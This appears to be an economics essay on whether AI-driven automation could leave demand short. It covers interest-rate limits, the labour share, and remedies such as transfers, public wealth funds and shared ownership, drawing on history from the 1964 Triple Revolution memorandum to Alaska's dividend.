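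Central banks can't easily cut interest rates far below zero, a limit economists call the zero lower bound. If a bank charged customers 2.4% a year to hold their money, many would withdraw it and keep cash, which pays zero. Storing large amounts of cash is inconvenient, so rates can go slightly below zero. The European Central Bank's deposit rate reached −0.5% in 2019.

Expected falls in prices make the limit worse. If people expect prices to fall by 2% a year, someone who borrows at zero interest repays in dollars that buy 2% more each year, so the real rate is still 2%. Even a cut to zero therefore adds nothing to spending in the example, and output stays at 57. If AI made all prices fall year after year, people with fixed incomes would benefit, but the central bank would lose much of its power to fight a slump.

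If low interest rates restore demand, they do so mainly through purchases by people other than displaced workers. A displaced worker gains only if some of those purchases create a job for her.

### The 2010s

In December 2008 the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate close to the zero lower bound and kept it there for seven years. US unemployment peaked at 10% in 2009 and did not fall below 5% until 2016. In 2013 the economist Larry Summers revived the term "secular stagnation" for the possibility that the natural interest rate had fallen too low for central banks to reach.

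Unemployment did fall to 3.5% by the end of 2019, although the labour share was still far below its level in 2000. So an economy with a low labour share can employ nearly everyone, but this recovery took a decade and was helped by large government deficits and central bank bond purchases. Because the slump began with a housing and banking crisis, we can't tell from the 2010s how much the lower labour share contributed to weak demand.

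*The R∗–Labor Share Nexus* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), by Sophia Cho and John Williams of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examines the US labour share and the estimated natural interest rate over a longer period. From 1970 to 2000, the labour share was between 60% and 65%, and the estimated natural rate was between 2.5% and 4%. The labour share has since fallen to about 55% and the natural rate to about 1%.

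Cho and Williams found that, in the long run, a natural rate of interest one percentage point lower is associated with a labour share about 2.5 points lower. When the labour share differs from the level implied by the natural rate, half of the gap closes in about nine months. The relationship held in several periods and wasn't simply the result of both series trending downwards.

Over-saving theories predict that the natural rate of interest, the rate needed to keep everyone employed, falls when income shifts to owners who save more of it. The correlation between the natural rate and the labour share fits this prediction, but in Cho and Williams's equation, the natural rate helps determine the labour share, rather than the reverse. They also suggest that the two may share causes, such as slower productivity growth and longer lives, and warn that the correlation doesn't prove causation. The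 natural rate can't be observed directly, so it has to be estimated.

Cho and Williams add that faster growth might raise both the natural rate and the labour share. AI could break this pattern if it speeds up growth while replacing workers.

### Interest rates in late 2026

In late 2026, the United States has high inflation rather than the low inflation of the 2010s. The Federal Reserve voted unanimously to raise interest rates in September (Federal Reserve, 2026). In October it kept its main rate between 3.75% and 4%, and said that investment was robust and inflation still elevated (Morningstar, *Text of Fed's October Monetary Policy Statement*, 2026). AI has therefore not yet caused a general fall in prices. The Overshoot calculates that American output per hour grew only about 2% in the year to the second quarter, close to its long-run trend.

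Borrowing to build AI may be pushing interest rates up. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) record that yields on two- to ten-year government bonds rose by about 0.35 percentage points before the September meeting. Market commentators attributed the rise partly to heavy borrowing by companies building AI infrastructure, and also to geopolitical tensions and expectations of higher policy rates. If owners' savings were piling up unborrowed, these companies would not have to compete so hard for money.

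Fed policymakers disagree about how AI will affect interest rates, as Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note. Fed chair Kevin Warsh argues that AI will hold down inflation and allow lower rates, according to *From AI productivity to disinflation* (Thiagarajan, Mocuta and Im, 2026). A Reuters columnist describes a growing consensus that AI investment and faster growth will instead raise the natural rate of interest.

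Garicano leans towards the second view. He told Epoch AI that for forty years ageing populations and slow growth made people want to hold more assets, which raised asset prices and lowered interest rates. AI companies are now issuing many new assets to pay for their investment, and young people who expect to be much richer later may save less. But he accepted that AI could push rates down if inequality grows, because the rich save more, or if workers save more because they fear for their jobs.

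Both views could be right at different times, as in Fornaro and Wolf's model, where the natural rate rises during the building boom and drops afterwards. High rates during a data centre boom are therefore weak evidence about rates in the years after it. If the boom ended now, the Fed could cut its rate by almost four percentage points before reaching zero. It cut by about five points in each of the recessions that began in 2001 and 2007.

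## Purchasing power from transfers and shared ownership

A government can also close a demand gap by giving money to people who will spend it. Transfers, such as benefits or a basic income, are income that people receive without having to work or own anything.

In the AI version of the example economy, total spending would fall 25.5 short of buying the full output of 130. Suppose the government taxes owners 51 a year and pays the money to workers, including the 35 without jobs.

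| | Without the transfer | With the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' income, all spent | 39 | 90 |
| Owners' income after tax | 91 | 40 |
| Owners' spending | 45.5 | 20 |
| Investment | 20 | 20 |
| Total spending at an output of 130 | 104.5 | 130 |

Owners would have spent half of the 51 anyway, so each unit that changes hands adds only 0.5 to total spending. That is why it takes 51 to close a gap of 25.5. More generally:

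transfer needed = owners' income − (investment ÷ fraction of income that owners save)

If firms invested 30 instead of 20, a transfer of 31 would be enough. If owners also spent 60% of their income instead of half, the transfer could fall to 16. A larger transfer is needed if recipients save some of it. With investment at 20 and owners spending half their income, the transfer would have to be about 64 if recipients saved a tenth of it.

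A tax of 51 takes 56% of owners' income but leaves them no poorer than they would be in the slump. Without the transfer, output settles at 57 and owners earn 40. With it, they earn 91 and keep 40 after tax. This follows from Kalecki's profit equation, because owners' consumption and investment are 20 each in both cases. Each owner would still do best by avoiding the tax while the others paid it.

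The government could also borrow the money. Owners would then keep their 91 and save 45.5. Firms would use 20 of those savings for investment, and the government would borrow the other 25.5 and give it to workers. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a Levy Economics Institute paper, Wray (2026) notes that a deficit-financed basic income would finance profits in this way. A borrowed transfer can be half as large as one funded by taxes, but the government would have to borrow about 20% of output every year. If output grew by 5% a year, government debt would level off at roughly four times annual output, and most of the interest would go to owners.

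### Who pays and who receives

| Route | Who pays | Who receives | Effect on saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Mostly employers, through payroll taxes | People who recently lost a job | Falls, because recipients spend most of it |
| Basic income | Taxpayers | Everyone | Falls if owners pay most of the tax |
| Public wealth fund | Companies the fund owns, through dividends | Every citizen | Falls once the fund pays out, but may rise while the government builds it up |
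| Employee shares | Other shareholders, whose stakes shrink | People with jobs at the company | Falls only if employees spend more of the profits than the old owners did |
| Pensions | Workers and employers, or taxpayers | Retired people | In funded schemes, rises while people contribute and falls when they retire |

Unemployment insurance can replace lost wages, but it doesn't share out the gains from AI. If the state pays every unemployed worker the old wage of 0.6, the 100 workers always have 60 to spend between them. Output then settles at 100, as before AI, and 30 of potential output goes unused. With benefits at half the old wage, output settles at about 82. American unemployment insurance usually replaces about half of a worker's pay for up to six months, and graduates who have never had a job get nothing.

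A basic income would reach them. Dividing 51 equally among the 100 workers would give each 0.51, so a displaced worker would have 15% less than the old wage and an employed worker would have 1.11 in total. This would let people keep buying goods, but in the AI Layoff Trap model it does not slow automation.

A wealth fund would have to own 56% of the capital in the example to pay out 51 a year. Changing who owns capital does not by itself raise demand. If the new owners also saved half their profits, the gap would still be 25.5, but displaced workers would have an income.

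### The Triple Revolution

The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum on automation, nuclear weapons and human rights. Its signers, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the civil rights organizer Bayard Rustin, argued that computers and self-regulating machines could soon produce almost unlimited output with little human labour, but that most people could buy goods only if they had a job. They said this link between jobs and income was now "the main brake on the almost unlimited capacity of a cybernated productive system". In their account, people living on small benefits became "minimum consumers", so firms did not make the goods these people would otherwise have bought, and other workers lost their jobs.

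The committee wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right, whether they worked or not. For the transition, it proposed at least $2 billion a year of public works, up to a million low-cost homes a year, training for another 100,000 teachers annually, and heavier taxes on excess profits. Two of the signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, thought that such job programmes belonged to the old economy and that machines should do any new conventional work.

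The memorandum's main evidence was that unemployment had been at least 5.5% since 1960 while output per hour grew by more than 3.5% a year. Within two years unemployment had fallen below 4%, after a large tax cut and rising spending on the Vietnam War. The machines of 1964 could not yet do most people's jobs, so ordinary increases in demand were enough to put people back to work. The committee's argument about jobs and income would apply much better to an economy where machines could also do the jobs created by new demand.

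Some socialists thought the committee was too hopeful. Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) accepted most of its analysis but concluded that the paradox "cannot be resolved within capitalism". Life magazine's editorial *Machine Wants Our Jobs, Let's Buy It* (1964) called the guaranteed income "instant socialism" and proposed that workers own the machines and live on the dividends. It modeled this proposal on the Homestead Acts, which had given land to settlers a century earlier.

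### Kelso's plan for new capitalists

Life took part of its plan from the lawyer Louis Kelso and the philosopher Mortimer Adler. In *The Capitalist Manifesto* (1958), they argued that people should shift gradually from living on wages to living on capital. They claimed that capital produced about 90% of American wealth, that about 5% of households owned most of it, and that labour nevertheless received more than 70% of income. The 90% figure is doubtful, though their argument for wider ownership doesn't depend on it. A crane and its driver achieve nothing without each other, so nobody can say how much of the work each one did.

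Kelso and Adler blamed the concentration of ownership on the way companies pay for growth. According to an essay republished by the Kelso Institute (2014), conventional finance ties ownership of new capital to ownership of old capital. If a company buys a machine out of its profits, for example, the machine belongs to its existing shareholders. Kelso and Adler therefore wanted banks to lend people money to buy new shares, with a public corporation insuring the loans as the government already did for mortgages.

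Suppose a worker borrows $10,000 at 5% to buy shares that pay $900 a year in dividends. If she uses all the dividends to repay the loan, she owns the shares outright after about 17 years. Until then, the shares add nothing to what she can spend. The plan fails if AI makes the company unprofitable, or if she needs the income before the loan is paid off.

Kelso and Adler knew that saving could cause trouble. They wanted to keep steep income taxes on the rich until ownership had spread, to prevent "savings in excess of capital formation", the danger Hobson described. They would also have required mature companies to pay out all their profits. But they did not want employees to sell their shares and spend the proceeds, because the point was to build lasting estates. They proposed taxing inheritances according to how much capital the heir already had, so that a gift to someone with little capital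 would be tax-free.

Congress gave tax advantages to Kelso's employee share plans in the 1970s, and the plans now have about 15 million participants in the United States. Most participants still depend on their wages, and people whom no company hires cannot join.

### Meade's rich version of Mauritius

The British economist James Meade reached similar conclusions after studying Mauritius, where a few families owned the sugar estates and a fast-growing population competed for work. In *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property*, Meade (1964) feared that automation could make Britain a richer version of Mauritius, in which a few owners would receive most of the income and displaced workers would become their butlers and kitchen maids.

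He showed how much this depends on the wage share. In Britain in 1959, the 5% of people with the highest incomes received about 66% of property income and 17% of earnings. If 85% of all income came from work, they would receive 24% of the total. If automation reduced the share from work to 75%, they would receive 29%. If it fell to 30%, as in the AI example, the same arithmetic gives them 51%.

Meade compared several responses. Minimum wages would protect people who kept their jobs but reduce the number of jobs. Taxes and benefits would let wages fall until everyone had work while keeping incomes fairly equal, but the necessary taxes might discourage work, saving and risk-taking. He was more interested in spreading property among citizens or having the state own some of it.

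His formula for how fast a person's property grows shows why it matters when this happens:

growth rate of property = fraction of income saved × (wages + return on property) ÷ property

Suppose a worker earns $40,000, owns $10,000 of shares that return 4%, and saves a tenth of her income. Her property grows by about 40% in a year. A millionaire who has no wages, earns a 6% return, and saves half of it increases his property by 3%. If AI takes the worker's job, her property grows by only 0.4%, even if she can still save a tenth of her dividends. Wages let people with little property catch up, so broad ownership would be much harder to achieve through ordinary saving after mass job displacement.

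The state could build up property on citizens' behalf. The compilation *On Citizen's Income and related topics* shows that Meade proposed this from 1935 onward. The government would own shares in companies without managing them and pay part of the return to everyone as a "social dividend". He thought that funding an adequate dividend from income tax alone might mean raising the basic rate from 25% to 80%. But a government that runs budget surpluses to buy shares reduces spending in the economy while it saves. During a demand gap, collecting taxes in the form of shares would do less harm.

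### Proposals since 2020

Andrew Yang campaigned for the US presidency in 2020 on a payment of $1,000 a month to every adult, citing automation. The payments would cost about $3 trillion a year. In a 2021 essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that large companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year, and that landowners pay a tax of 2.5% of their land's value. He predicted that this could pay each American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade.

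OpenAI returned to the idea in April with *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), presented as a starting point for discussion. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes its call for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would include citizens who own no shares. According to a summary by corsummit, AI companies would supply part of the initial money, and taxes would shift from wages towards corporate income, capital gains and automated labour. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) reports that some safety-net payments would start automatically. OraCore's *OpenAI’s public wealth fund pitch could reshape AI gains* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders favours a much larger transfer through a 50% stock tax.

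Wray put the combined value of Nvidia, Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI at $17 trillion in early 2026. If a public fund owned half of that and paid out 4% a year, each American would get about $1,000 a year, which would be useful extra income but could not replace a wage. The fund is meant for a case in which AI replaces most workers and these companies receive the income, and the dividend would then be far larger.

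The US government has chosen a smaller form of shared ownership. Under a 2025 law, it deposits $1,000 in an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 5% after inflation, that would grow to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. Nobody can spend the money before then, so for now it adds to saving.

The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have proposed relying more on consumption taxes as wages shrink, and later taxing AI capital itself. A consumption tax is harder to avoid than a tax on profits, but owners who save half their income would not pay it on that half.

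### American incomes in 2020 and 2021

The pandemic showed that households can keep buying after they lose wages. In spring 2020 the US government sent most adults $1,200 and added $600 a week to unemployment benefits. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra calculated that about three-quarters of eligible unemployed workers could receive more in benefits than they had earned. Total pay fell by roughly a tenth between February and April, yet disposable income rose by about 13% in April.

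Households left much of the money unspent at first. Consumer spending fell by about 13% in April, and households saved about a third of their disposable income. Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Michael Weber found in a survey that people had spent or planned to spend about 40% of their first payment, and used the rest to save or repay debt. But by March 2021, when Congress approved another $1,400 per person, consumer spending was above its pre-pandemic level, even though about 8 million fewer people had jobs. By the official measure that counts benefits, poverty fell from about 12% in 2019 to 8% in 2021, and rose again when the payments ended.

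This is good evidence that transfers can replace wages as a source of demand for a year or two. It is weaker evidence about a permanent scheme, because the government borrowed most of the money, recipients expected to go back to work, and the closure of restaurants and theatres explains part of the early saving.

### Alaska's dividend

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from a fund that it started with oil royalties and invests around the world. Küng's *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers* (2020) used records of individual transactions and found that Alaskans spent about 25% of the dividend on services and non-durable goods within three months. Households with high incomes and plenty of money in the bank spent more than half. His *Revisiting the Response of Household Spending to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend* (2015) attributed an earlier finding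 of no response mostly to errors in the incomes people reported.

These results fit badly with the usual assumption that the rich spend a smaller share of any extra dollar than the poor do. But they concern a small, predictable yearly payment, which a well-off family can spend more freely than it would spend half its income.

Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that resembled it before 1982. The dividend had no detectable effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Evidence from lottery winners suggests that a payment of this size should have reduced employment by about 1.7 points. Jones and Marinescu think extra spending by recipients created enough jobs to offset that reduction. They did not test this directly,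 but, as their explanation predicts, employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell elsewhere.

The dividend paid the average family about $3,900 a year, so most Alaskans still needed a job. The study therefore can't show how many people would work if the dividend covered their living costs.

### Oil states

Some oil exporters come closer to an economy in which most income is not wages. In Kuwait, oil provides around nine-tenths of export earnings, but the industry employs few people. The state passes on much of the money by giving citizens jobs, and about four-fifths of employed Kuwaitis work for the government. Norway has put its oil income into a fund worth about $2 trillion, and the government normally spends about 3% of the fund's value each year on public services. Norwegians don't get cheques from the fund, and most adults have ordinary jobs.

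In 2010 Iran cut fuel and bread subsidies and began paying nearly everyone a monthly sum that came to about 29% of the median household's income. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei found no general fall in the amount people worked. High inflation soon eroded much of the payment's value.

Oil income can also stay with a country's elite. In Equatorial Guinea, it raised average income to near European levels in the 2000s, but most people remained poor.

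These countries show that households can live on income from exports they did little to produce, if the state passes that income on. But foreigners buy the oil, so the same evidence doesn't establish that a world economy could sell its output this way. Much of what citizens buy with the proceeds is also made abroad, and in the Gulf states migrant workers with no claim on the oil money do most of the private-sector work.

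### Tax avoidance, inflation and incentives

Owners in the example give up 56% of their income, so they have a strong reason to move it. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinational companies shift 36% of their foreign profits to tax havens. AI profits may be easier to shift than those of a car factory, since they depend heavily on software and patents that a company can register anywhere. If the tax also made firms cut investment from 20 to 15, the transfer needed would rise from 51 to 61, or 67% of owners' income.

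Meade expected migration and capital movements to limit what any one country could do, and suggested that the European Community should pay a modest basic income that national governments could add to. A fund that owns shares has an advantage here, because a company that moves its profits to Bermuda still owes the fund its portion of any dividend.

Transfers cause inflation if firms cannot produce what people want to buy. US consumer prices rose by 7% in 2021, when supply chains were already strained. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco estimated that government support had added about 3 percentage points to inflation by the end of that year. With inflation above the Fed's target in late 2026, a large new transfer paid for by borrowing would probably raise inflation again unless AI had already created spare capacity.

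Meade proposed varying the dividend, raising it in slumps and cutting it when prices rose too fast. He saw no great administrative difficulty in this. The political difficulty is greater, because a cut would leave people with no other income less money for food and rent.

Transfers can also weaken the incentive to work. This does little harm if nobody wants to hire the recipients, but the example economy still needs 65 workers, some of whom might leave their jobs for a secure income of 0.51. Employers would then have to pay more for unpleasant work, as Meade expected would happen in a society where everyone owned property. The evidence from Alaska and Iran suggests that smaller payments do not keep many people from working.

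### Income without bargaining power

Strikes give workers bargaining power because employers lose money when work stops. People whose work nobody needs have to rely on votes, laws and the goodwill of those who control their income. Meade thought this dependence was a serious weakness of a welfare state, even one that made incomes equal. A person with property can live on it for a time and "snap his fingers" at an employer or official, while a person without any has to keep qualifying for help.

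Alaska shows that a dividend can shrink even when people still have votes. The state's Permanent Fund was worth $91.9 billion in 2026 and sent $3.8 billion to the state budget (Alaska News, *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state as it grows*, 2026). The legislature set that year's dividend at $1,000 and added $200 for energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). Keithley, who campaigns against dividend cuts, calculates in *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026) that the formula still in state law would have paid about $3,900. The money withheld from dividends helps pay for public services that residents also use, but legislators decided how to divide the money and can change the dividend every year.

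Individual shares are harder for a government to take away, but poor people can sell them in an emergency and be left with nothing. A fund that nobody can sell avoids this, but its beneficiaries depend on whoever runs it.

### People with no wages, assets or transfers

If no money reaches the displaced workers, they might still produce for one another. The 35 in the example can grow food, repair houses, teach and nurse. Each sale would give the seller the means to buy from a neighbour, so Say's law would work fairly well among them. Cheap AI-made goods would not necessarily put them out of business, because they couldn't buy those goods without outside money.

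Meade saw the value of such work. He objected to compulsory limits on working hours partly because they would stop workers from providing services that other workers wanted. He also imagined acting, painting and sport flourishing among people of equal means. But he was describing citizens who already had an income from property.

Suppose each of the 35 people can produce goods and services worth 0.3, half the old wage, using land, tools and electricity that cost 0.1. Together they produce 10.5, but they have to sell 3.5 of it outside the group to pay for these inputs, and buyers there may not want anything they make. If automated farms and data centres bid up land and power prices until each person's inputs cost 0.3, the group will have nothing left to live on.

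Argentina's barter clubs tried something similar when the economy collapsed in 2001 and 2002. At the peak, perhaps 2 million people belonged to the clubs and traded in credits that the clubs printed. Most of the clubs failed within about a year, after organizers and counterfeiters issued too many credits and prices soared. Members could bake and sew for one another, but they struggled to get flour and cloth, which suppliers outside the clubs sold for pesos.
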